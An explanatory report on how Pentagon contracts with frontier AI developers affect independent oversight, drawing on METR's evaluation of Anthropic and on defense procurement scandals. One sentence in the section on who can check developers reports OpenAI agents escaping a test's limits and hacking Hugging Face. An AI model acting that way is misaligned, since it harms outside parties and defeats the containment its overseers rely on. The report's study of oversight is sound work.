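# How defense contracting ties affect independent oversight of frontier AI developers

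## What independent oversight of AI developers is, and what defense work they do

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) announced agreements with all four to build AI tools for the military. Some of their models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

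Over the same period, legislators, regulators and researchers have been trying to find out how capable these companies' models are and what could go wrong with them. Independent oversight means scrutiny by a body that neither the developer nor its customer controls. The Pentagon is now a powerful customer, so its dealings with the developers affect how much others can learn about these companies.

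### Who can check a developer today

Several bodies with very different powers oversee frontier AI. Some governments run specialist testing units. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, according to a Foreign Office written answer of December 3, 2026 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). It needs the developers' permission to do this. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The American counterpart to the institute is CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, also takes part in testing.

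Private evaluators do some of the most detailed work. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it also helps the British institute and the European Union's AI Office. It cannot force companies to give it access. They do so because they want a credible outside assessment or because they have promised to. Anthropic noted in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it and other companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with external auditors or evaluators.

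Regulators in California and the EU enforce legal duties on AI developers. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to give outside testers access. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand documents, and fine the model's maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

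The US Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses, and it approves the Pentagon's budget. A committee of a foreign parliament has far less power over a company in San Francisco. Courts can order a company or a government department to produce records relevant to a case, but only after someone with standing has sued.

Journalists cannot compel a developer to release its files, but they can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept sued under the Act and obtained the best public record of the defense agreements, more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Many of the documents were heavily redacted on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

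Employees know more than any of these bodies but have the least power to compel developers to do anything. They can speak out, and the California law protects some of them from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger.

### Four tests, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four tests are a better guide to whether an overseer does any good than its formal powers are. It needs access to the models, data and staff that would settle the question it is examining, not only to what the developer chooses to show. It needs an independent budget and appointment process, so that neither the developer nor its customer can select it, cut its funding or dismiss it. It needs freedom to publish. Finally, the developer, a regulator or a minister must have a duty to respond to its findings. An overseer that has only access can do no more than advise in confidence, and freedom to publish without access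 allows only outside commentary.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good case to test them on, because few outsiders have had so much access to a developer. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone can check. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

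That estimate has a wide margin of error. It starts from a combined benchmark score. METR estimated that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. Readers would need to see the evidence to judge which of these numbers to trust.

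METR had good access to the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk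 Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a correction nobody could have made from the public version alone.

Independence is harder to judge. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free tokens (the units companies use to meter model use), which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. But Anthropic decided which evaluators got access, and METR needs developers to keep giving it access.

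Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with the companies had shaped the assessment's design and some of METR's judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment.

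Criticism does not always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in October Anthropic gave METR's staff access close to an employee's. This is only one company, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond to criticism.

The test of publication gave the worst result. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other AI developers.

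Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms let it veto publication altogether. But those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The November team worked under better terms, but its deeper access gave it far more information that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. Giving evaluators more access can therefore lead to a larger share of their published report being redacted.

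How much this matters depends on the state of the science. A financial auditor can give a bare verdict because everyone knows the accounting standards behind it, but frontier AI has no equivalent standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic defends redaction by arguing that some of the information would help malicious actors or rivals, and that a trusted outsider's reasoned conclusion is better than nothing. Both points can be right, but relying on an outsider's conclusion still means that everyone else has to take METR's word.

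METR also had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings. The nearest thing to a demand came from Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, who asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on December 4 that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not hand over the missing material, and accepted that this made the work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote back the same day to request a confidential copy by December 11, with no penalty for refusing. He pointed out that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private.

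Oversight of a frontier developer was already partial and dependent on the developer's consent, for ordinary commercial reasons that did not involve military secrets. Any change that defense work makes to oversight, for better or worse, starts from that low level.

### The defense agreements, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon announced its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). That ceiling does not show what any company has earned. The companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The contract documents that The Intercept obtained describe prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and warfighting.

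The Pentagon provides AI models on unclassified systems mainly through GenAI.mil, a portal it unveiled in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026, with clearance to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

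On classified networks, though, Anthropic was early. Its Claude models were among the few available there, mostly through Maven, a system from the data-analysis contractor Palantir. TechSpot reported that the military had used them in the Iran conflict and in the operation against Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later described the department as "single-threaded on one vendor", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*. He said the department couldn't simply switch on other models because they first had to be fitted into classified systems.

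The other developers moved onto those networks after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a follow-up deal that lacked prohibitions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier's products. On February 27 OpenAI amended its own agreement to cover classified work, a deal its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". The amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", all of which the government blacked out before releasing the document. The Intercept found no such section in its papers on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which might contain one.

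By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements for classified environments with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX. OpenAI and SpaceX had signed preliminary versions earlier. Michael presented the deals as a statement of support for "all lawful use cases", although several of the companies said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle supply the cloud systems that models run on, Nvidia supplies open models, and Reflection had not yet released a model. The frontier developers covered by the agreements were Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI.

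On September 10, 2026, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of Anthropic's classified work for the Pentagon had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal judge in California had ruled in August that the Pentagon's action against the company was illegal, but Michael said that a designation under a second law remained in effect while another court considered it.

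| Developer | July 2025 agreement | Classified networks | GenAI.mil (unclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $200 million | Agreement by May 2026 | Since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Amendment of February 27, 2026; wider agreement by May | Since August 31, 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Up to $200 million | Preliminary agreement, then a wider one by May 2026 | Since August 31, 2026 |
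| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | In use earlier; about 90 percent of classified work moved elsewhere by September 2026 | Planned, then dropped |

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that these ties make developers dependent, secretive and protected. The developers' standing with the Pentagon matters more than the money, since $200 million is a modest sum for companies that spend billions. Under the agreements, developers may receive briefings on military missions and the Pentagon's plans for AI, and the Pentagon can withdraw that access from a company that displeases it. This gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in its model. An official whose operations rely on the model also has a reason to keep quiet, and classification gives both of them a lawful way to do so.

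A government that cannot easily replace a developer will hesitate to fine, delay or halt it, even if nobody is corrupt. By Michael's own account, the Pentagon could not easily replace its one classified supplier, and the replacement took months even after the department had decided on it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, raised a related concern with The Intercept about the agreements, which have the companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon. She considers this a conflict of interest and a poor substitute for independent assessment.

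The opposing hypothesis is that the Pentagon, as a demanding customer with legal power and cleared staff, sees more than any outsider ever will. METR depends on an invitation, and the chair of a parliamentary committee can do little more than write letters. The Pentagon can put access into a contract, refuse to pay, and bar a supplier that will not cooperate. Its employees include people with security clearances, which weakens the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions, because what a cleared official reads need not reach a rival laboratory. The agreements already provide for briefings on how the newest models perform. The Pentagon also has its own reason to be strict, since a model that fails in a military operation can get people killed. It now has several suppliers, so it can do without one of them.

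The record so far fits neither account well. OpenAI and Google both took part in METR's pilot assessment, which ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026, and OpenAI signed its classified amendment during those weeks. METR said the pilot gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than its earlier exercises. Defense work had not closed the two companies to outsiders at that point, though the pilot covered their internal use of AI and not their military products.

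The Pentagon's best-documented demand of a developer has been for fewer restrictions, which counts against the hopeful account. Two of the documents The Intercept received show the department asking OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals of military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Even as drafts, they suggest that a customer can be very demanding about things other than safety.

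The Pentagon may well see more than METR does, but what it looks for and whom it tells are harder questions. A military customer could have enough access, and get quick responses from its supplier, while publishing nothing and answering to nobody outside its own chain of command. The public would benefit only if the customer's findings reached a body that neither the military nor the developer controls.

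Influence could run in either direction through several channels: contractors' spending and lobbying to win over the officials who buy from them, the movement of staff between government and its suppliers, inspection rights in defense contracts, the pressure a customer can put on a company that refuses its terms, classification, safety tests by agencies that also use the models, and the legal exemptions that come with defense work. Most of these problems arose in nuclear weapons and other secret programs decades before they arose in AI. The history of those programs includes attempts to separate the overseer from the program and to give outside reviewers access.

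## How contractors have gained influence over the officials who buy from them

A military contractor can gain influence over the officials who buy from it without bribing anyone. Most of that influence comes from the way governments buy weapons, and it builds up over years. Some contractors have also paid bribes or offered jobs, and two of those cases are unusually well documented in public records because prosecutors and senators obtained private conversations.

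### How a supplier comes to sway its buyer

Contractors' influence starts with a shortage of alternative suppliers. The Pentagon is the only customer in its market and cannot let supplies run out, but new suppliers struggle to enter. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* gives the example of submarines, where a shipyard costs billions of dollars before it delivers anything. Once one company owns and manages a whole program, it gets the follow-on contracts without competition. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such a company can dictate terms, schedules and costs.

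Contractors also gain allies in Congress. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, note that traditional contractors have spread the manufacture of major weapons across many congressional districts. A member of Congress whose constituents build part of an aircraft has a reason to defend it, even when Pentagon testers have found faults. An official who wants to cut the program then has to persuade legislators whose voters would lose work.

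Lobbying can change oversight rules as well as contract sizes. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, blamed contractor associations for a decade of "acquisition reform" that had loosened checks on the prices companies charged. POGO (2002) argued that those checks mattered most where mergers had left very few suppliers, because competition could no longer keep prices fair.

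Officials also come to rely on the supplier's expertise. The engineers who know a complex weapon best usually work for its maker, so officials ask them what it can do and whether a fault matters. In AI, Congress also went to the industry for advice on policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. The advice may have been sound, but an official who knows less than the adviser cannot easily tell where the adviser's interests have shaped it.

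By this stage the government is reluctant to punish the company. The strongest ordinary sanction is debarment, which shuts a company out of new federal contracts for a fixed period. Suspension does the same during an investigation. Federal rules treat both as ways to protect the government, not as punishment, and an agency can make exceptions for a supplier it needs. Debarring the only maker of a missile would hurt the armed forces as well as the company.

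### Operation Ill Wind

Operation Ill Wind, a federal investigation that began in 1986, examined bribery in military purchasing. Its most senior target was Melvyn Paisley, who ran research and engineering for the Navy under President Reagan after 28 years at Boeing. Two Boeing executives had accused Paisley in the late 1970s of bribing military officials and bugging competitors' offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Navy Official Pleads Guilty in Defense Probe* (1991). He was not indicted, Boeing took no action, and he later got the Navy job.

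Fortune's *Inside the Biggest Pentagon Scam* (1993) reconstructs the schemes from court papers. Paisley worked with a consultant, William Galvin, whose clients included several large contractors. In December 1985 the two planned to steer a classified Navy program to Martin Marietta, with a subcontract going to a company in which Paisley secretly held a stake. When a Navy official questioned the arrangement, Paisley angrily overruled the official.

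Paisley rigged a radar competition for Sperry, which soon became part of Unisys. Sperry's supposedly final offer was too high, so Paisley blocked the award to a rival, pressed colleagues to change the terms, and passed Galvin information about a competing bid. Sperry won the second round at $45 million. A Sperry vice president, Charles Gardner, then used a consultant's shell companies to buy Paisley's Idaho condominium for $149,000, and the companies resold it fifteen months later for $100,000. Gardner could sign consulting contracts of up to $1 million but kept each one to $100,000, which avoided the auditors' scrutiny. Sperry charged its consultants' fees to its military contracts, so the government normally paid for the bribes.

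Paisley left office in March 1987 and collected more than $500,000 in consulting fees over the next fifteen months. He took General Electric's price data for a fighter engine with him. Pratt & Whitney, a division of United Technologies, revised its own figures to match and kept its 30 percent share of the order.

The Navy's purchasing system did not catch any of this. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Government closes in on fraud indictments in Pentagon scandal*, the case began when a consultant offered competitors' cost data to an employee of a company bidding for a Marine Corps contract. Someone, whom the Los Angeles Times identifies as a former Marine Corps official, told the FBI and the Naval Investigative Service. Investigators tapped the phone of William Parkin, a consultant, and what they heard gave them grounds to tap Galvin and Paisley. The naval investigators belonged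 to the same service as Paisley, but the prosecution was run by a US attorney, over whom he had no authority.

Paisley pleaded guilty in June 1991 and was sentenced to four years in prison. The conviction of Victor Cohen, a deputy assistant secretary of the Air Force, in August 1991 was the fiftieth, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. By January 1993, Fortune counted convictions of nine officials, 42 consultants and executives, and seven companies, with two trials still to come. In *The Fourteenth Major Frank B. Creekmore Lecture*, a lawyer whose firm represented some of the defendants put the final number at ninety companies and individuals.

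Congress and the Pentagon changed the rules before most of the trials. Congress passed the Procurement Integrity Act in 1988 in response to Ill Wind and substantially amended it in 1996, according to the Department of Justice's note for prosecutors, *Procurement Integrity Act*. The Act restricts the disclosure of bid information and governs job talks between procurement officials and bidders. Also in 1988, Congress made major procurement fraud a separate crime, with ten-year sentences and fines of $10 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The Pentagon required a higher official's approval for any second round of "best and final" offers, the device Paisley had used for Sperry. Fortune judged that such changes made it only slightly harder for a determined person to break the law.

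### The Boeing tanker lease

The new law did not stop Darleen Druyun, the senior civilian acquisition official in the Air Force, from discussing a job with Boeing while she still oversaw its contracts. In the early 2000s the Air Force wanted to replace its aging refueling aircraft by leasing 100 converted 767s from Boeing, under a plan worth $23.5 billion. Druyun negotiated an early version of the lease. In January 2003 she joined Boeing as a vice president on $250,000 a year.

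She later admitted to awarding Boeing more than $5 billion in contracts in exchange for jobs for herself, her daughter and her son-in-law, according to press reports that Senator John McCain placed in the Congressional Record (2004). Boeing said it had not known of any favoritism.

Boeing had other sources of influence besides her. Three of the four congressional committees with a say in the lease had approved it by September 2003. In March of that year, Defense News ran an article supporting it under the name of Archie Clemins, a retired admiral and former commander of the Pacific Fleet. Boeing had come up with the idea for the article and supplied a writer, and Clemins had done paid consulting for the company. The newspaper later apologized for not asking him about Boeing's role or his consulting. Military Aerospace Technology reports that one Air Force official described favorable press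 as "3rd party support at its best". It contrasts the campaign with the work of independent analysts at bodies such as the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office.

Several outsiders together uncovered the scandal. The Pentagon's inspector general was already investigating whether Druyun had given Boeing a competitor's confidential information. In September 2003, POGO's *Letter to Department of Defense, Inspector General regarding expansion of inquiry* urged him to also examine her close contacts with Boeing in the preceding months. In October, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, filed a complaint based on its chairman's research. Corruption Tracker's *The Boeing Tanker Case* credits McCain's investigation with finding the emails between Druyun and Boeing executives that explained the relationship. Boeing dismissed Druyun and its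 chief financial officer, Michael Sears, in November. Druyun served nine months in prison, and Sears served four.

Lockheed Martin, a Boeing competitor, also helped investigate. It was already suing Boeing over stolen documents from a rocket competition. After Druyun's plea, it asked the court for Boeing's emails about her, and a judge let its lawyers question a Boeing representative about six contract competitions. Unlike most outsiders, a losing bidder often has both a motive to look for favoritism and the legal means to demand evidence of it.

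The inspector general did much less than the Senate asked for. In December 2003 John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, requested an inquiry into everyone who had worked on the tanker lease, "top to bottom". Almost a year later Warner, McCain and Carl Levin learned that the office had looked only for evidence of crimes. They demanded a review of the managers too, which Inspector General Joseph Schmitz presented to the committee in June 2005 (Schmitz, 2005, *Oral Testimony of the Honorable Joseph E. Schmitz*). According to FlightGlobal, the review put the main blame on four former officials, including Druyun and the former Air Force secretary, James Roche. It found that they had skipped a required comparison of alternatives and wrongly treated the tanker as a commercial product.

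Schmitz had first sent the report to the White House counsel for review. According to POGO's *Defense Inspector General Originally Hid Boeing Role in Scandal Report*, Senator Charles Grassley complained that the resulting redactions had shielded people from accountability. Although an inspector general has excellent access to the Pentagon's files, Schmitz's office chose a narrow question, and the White House could redact its findings.

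McCain had more leverage. He held up military promotions and civilian nominations until the Air Force gave way, and Roche and the service's acquisition chief, Marvin Sambur, both resigned in November 2004. Congress banned the lease. The Pentagon promised a competition, and a European-American team won it at first. Boeing appealed, got the result overturned, and won the contract in 2011.

The Air Force's defenders had a fair point about the lease itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Blame Game* notes that Druyun left well before the final deal, and that its terms were much better for the service than her version. But this also makes her a poor explanation for why other senior officials kept bypassing the purchasing rules after she left. The review explained their conduct without relying on bribery.

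### What the mergers of the 1990s changed

The defense industry consolidated between the two scandals. The number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, has fallen from 51 to five since the early 1990s. Three suppliers now make 90 percent of missiles. Both figures come from a Pentagon report summarized in OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022).

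The Pentagon ended up with far fewer companies to choose from. Many accounts blame this on the "Last Supper", a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon leaders warned executives that falling budgets would not support all their companies. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that these accounts put too much weight on one decision and overlook other trends that mattered at least as much.

Carril and Duggan's *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2018) provides the best evidence on the effects of mergers among defense contractors. The five largest companies' share of contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, according to *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018), the NBER's summary of the study. Carril and Duggan found that concentration led the Pentagon to award more money without competition or after receiving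 only one bid, and shifted spending from fixed-price contracts toward cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a company's costs and adds a profit.

Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems or in total spending in the affected product markets, although critics of the mergers would expect prices to increase. They infer that the government kept prices down because it was often the only buyer, which left contractors with nowhere else to sell. This is evidence against the strong claim that a dominant contractor can dictate terms.

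For oversight, though, the shift to cost-plus contracts matters more than the price. The buyer has less need to inspect a company's books under a fixed-price contract, because the company bears any overrun, but a cost-plus contract protects the public only if somebody checks that the costs are real. The mergers therefore gave the Pentagon more costs to check while, by POGO's account, the industry was lobbying to weaken oversight. They also left fewer losing bidders who might do what Lockheed did to Boeing.

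Large contractors seldom seem to lose their position in the market because of misconduct, although the evidence is patchy. In the dozen years or so to 2002, 30 of the 43 largest federal contractors accumulated more than 400 enforcement cases, with at least 28 criminal convictions. Not all concerned procurement, and the count does not show how many deserved debarment. Lockheed Martin had such a record when it won the F-35 fighter contract, worth up to $200 billion, in 2001. The Creekmore lecturer recalled that the government debarred a good number of those convicted in the Ill Wind investigation. Yet Fortune still described United Technologies, one of the convicted companies, as the seventh-largest defense contractor in 1993.

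### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

Most AI developers, unlike traditional contractors, do not depend on the Pentagon for much of their income. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion in a year. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which would be 0.3 percent of that revenue even if the department paid it all within one year. The share was larger when Anthropic signed, because the company was much smaller then.

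The same $200 million ceiling is trivial for Google, at less than 0.1 percent of the $350 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, had in 2024. Google also shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If Google received all of that money in one year, it would add less than 3 percent to Alphabet's revenue. For OpenAI, the ceiling is roughly 1.5 percent of 2025 revenue, which most press accounts put at about $13 billion. Lockheed Martin, by comparison, received $76 billion from defense contracts in fiscal 2025, Toh and Ayoub calculate.

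xAI is different because of its owner. SpaceX was already among the 40 largest government contractors by defense revenue in 2025, on the strength of its satellite work. A quarrel over xAI's models could put a much larger business at risk, and SpaceX has more of the traditional contractor's reasons to keep its customer happy.

These numbers support the reply that companies with so little defense revenue do not depend on it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 and lost most of its classified work. Its revenue still grew 45 percent in the third quarter, and it had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to lose a $200 million customer.

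The federal government can hurt a developer in ways besides withholding defense contracts. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump had already told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. An order that removes a flagship product from the market can cost far more than losing a defense contract, especially for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic has applied to list on the Nasdaq, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Fortune put the company's valuation at nearly $1 trillion.

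Developers also want things from the government that are unrelated to weapons. By Mowshowitz's estimate, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which requires chips, electricity and building permits. The Trump administration has repealed a requirement that AI companies disclose safety test results, tried to block state AI laws, and relaxed export controls on advanced chips, though the relaxed controls help chip makers more directly than model developers.

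The Pentagon controls few of these decisions, and there is no good public evidence that any of them depended on a defense contract. But developers have to consider that the customer and the regulator answer to the same president. A company might accept military work at little profit, or keep quiet about a dispute, for the sake of goodwill elsewhere in the government, and that motive would not show up in its revenue figures.

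The newer defense technology companies still spend much less on lobbying than the older contractors. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million, about double its 2020 spending, and Anduril, a maker of drones and other autonomous systems, spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX, formerly Raytheon, $10.6 million. Anduril has also opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island, which may bring it the kind of local support that older contractors have. A frontier model has no comparable supply chain of parts, though data centers could give some communities an interest in a developer's success.

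Campaign money may matter more. In August 2025 a group of AI investors and companies set up Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to oppose candidates who want to slow AI deployment. They modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry-backed fund that spent heavily in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown and Representative Katie Porter, who both supported stricter regulation.

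The backers of Leading the Future include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several investors with a stake in defense. Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir and invested early in Anduril. Marc Andreessen also invested early in Anduril and advised the second Trump administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts. Some of the same people therefore have influence over both who runs the Pentagon and who writes AI law. These ties do not show that military sales motivate the fund, because its backers also stand to gain from weak regulation of commercial AI, which is a far bigger market.

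AI developers most resemble older contractors in that the military relies on them, but so far this reliance has been easier to undo. By mid-June 2026, the Pentagon said it had already moved about two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic, Fortune reported. Replacing a tanker fleet, by contrast, takes decades. Several companies are now approved for classified networks, so officials should find it easier to discipline one AI supplier than Boeing.

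Officials have less choice of supplier than it seems, because AI suppliers often depend on one another. Anthropic's model, for example, reached the military through both Amazon's and Palantir's systems. Toh and Ayoub warn that the shift to AI may replace one form of market concentration with another.

Having several suppliers also helps less when a regulation would apply to all of them. The Pentagon can drop one developer and buy from its rivals, but a safety law that delayed every new frontier model would delay the military's models too. Developers could then oppose the law as a threat to national defense, and officials who rely on their products would have a reason to agree. The industry already presents AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and Toh and Ayoub argue that this has added to the pressure to take shortcuts in military purchasing and testing.

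## What studies of job moves between government and contractors show

Darleen Druyun admitted trading Air Force contracts for jobs at Boeing, but most officials who leave the Pentagon for a contractor break no law. The frequent movement of people between government and the companies it buys from or oversees is called the revolving door. Economists, accountants and political scientists have tried to measure whether lawful moves also weaken oversight. Their results differ across agencies, and none of the main studies covers officials who buy or test AI models.

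### Two theories about an official's next job

According to the capture theory, officials who hope for a job in industry go easy on the companies that might hire them, even without striking a bargain. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) points out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would look the same in the data as an explicit deal.

The rival theory, known by names including human capital, signaling and schooling, is that officials who want industry jobs have reason to be stricter. If companies hire former officials for their expertise, an official gets a better job by mastering the rules and enforcing them hard. The prospect of a well-paid second career may also draw able people into government, and people who arrive from industry bring knowledge that an agency lacks.

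The capture and schooling theories predict different timing. Under capture, a company should benefit before it hires the official, and officials should favor likely employers rather than companies in general. Under schooling, officials who later leave should be at least as tough as their colleagues while in office, and any benefit to the company should come after the hire.

A benefit that comes after the hire is not necessarily good for the public, because a former official who knows how an agency makes decisions can help a company comply with the agency's rules or get around them.

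### How many people move

The most detailed counts come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It matched Pentagon personnel records with tax data for *Defense Contracting* (2008) and *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021). The Project On Government Oversight used public sources for its 2018 count, *Brass Parachutes*. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, counted retired four-star officers in 2023, and *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door* (2026) repeats the result.

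| Count | People included | Employers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | Former generals, admirals, senior executives and acquisition officials | 52 contractors, each with more than $500 million in 2005 awards | 2,435 employed in 2006 |
| GAO, 2021 | Senior and acquisition officials who left between 2014 and 2019 | 14 of the largest contractors | 1,718 employed in 2019 |
| POGO, 2018 | Senior officials, officers, members of Congress and senior staff who became executives, directors or lobbyists | 20 largest contractors | 645 instances |
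| Quincy Institute, 2023 | Four-star officers who had retired in the previous five years | The arms sector, including consulting and lobbying | Over 80 percent |

The later GAO total covers far fewer companies than the earlier one, so the two do not show a decline. Of the 1,718 people in the later total, 1,616 were acquisition officials, some as junior as an Army captain, and only 102 were generals, admirals or senior civilians. *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door*, though, describes the whole group as about 1,700 "senior government officials". The four-star figure covers only the top of the military, a few dozen people in five years. POGO counted instances rather than individuals, so a lobbyist with three contractor clients appears three times, but it also missed anyone whose move left no public record.

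Contractors often do not know how many former officials they employ. Ten of them reported 816 to GAO for 2019, but tax and personnel records showed 1,149. The gap was wider in the earlier study, where companies identified 1,263 of the 2,435 former officials, according to POGO's *Revolving Door Needs Repair*.

The counts are also weak evidence about AI developers, none of which was among GAO's 14 contractors. Raytheon employed 315 of the former officials, while four of the five companies that sold mainly commercial products employed ten or fewer each. AI developers sell commercial products too, so they may need fewer people who know how to get a weapon through the purchasing system.

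None of these counts measures an effect on oversight. GAO estimated in 2008 that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts connected with their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO added that this did not imply any violations. A company with many contracts has more use for former officials and more money to pay them, so contracts and hires would be correlated even if the hires had no effect. To find an effect, researchers have to compare how an official treated a future employer with how the same official treated everyone else, or compare how a company did before and after a hire.

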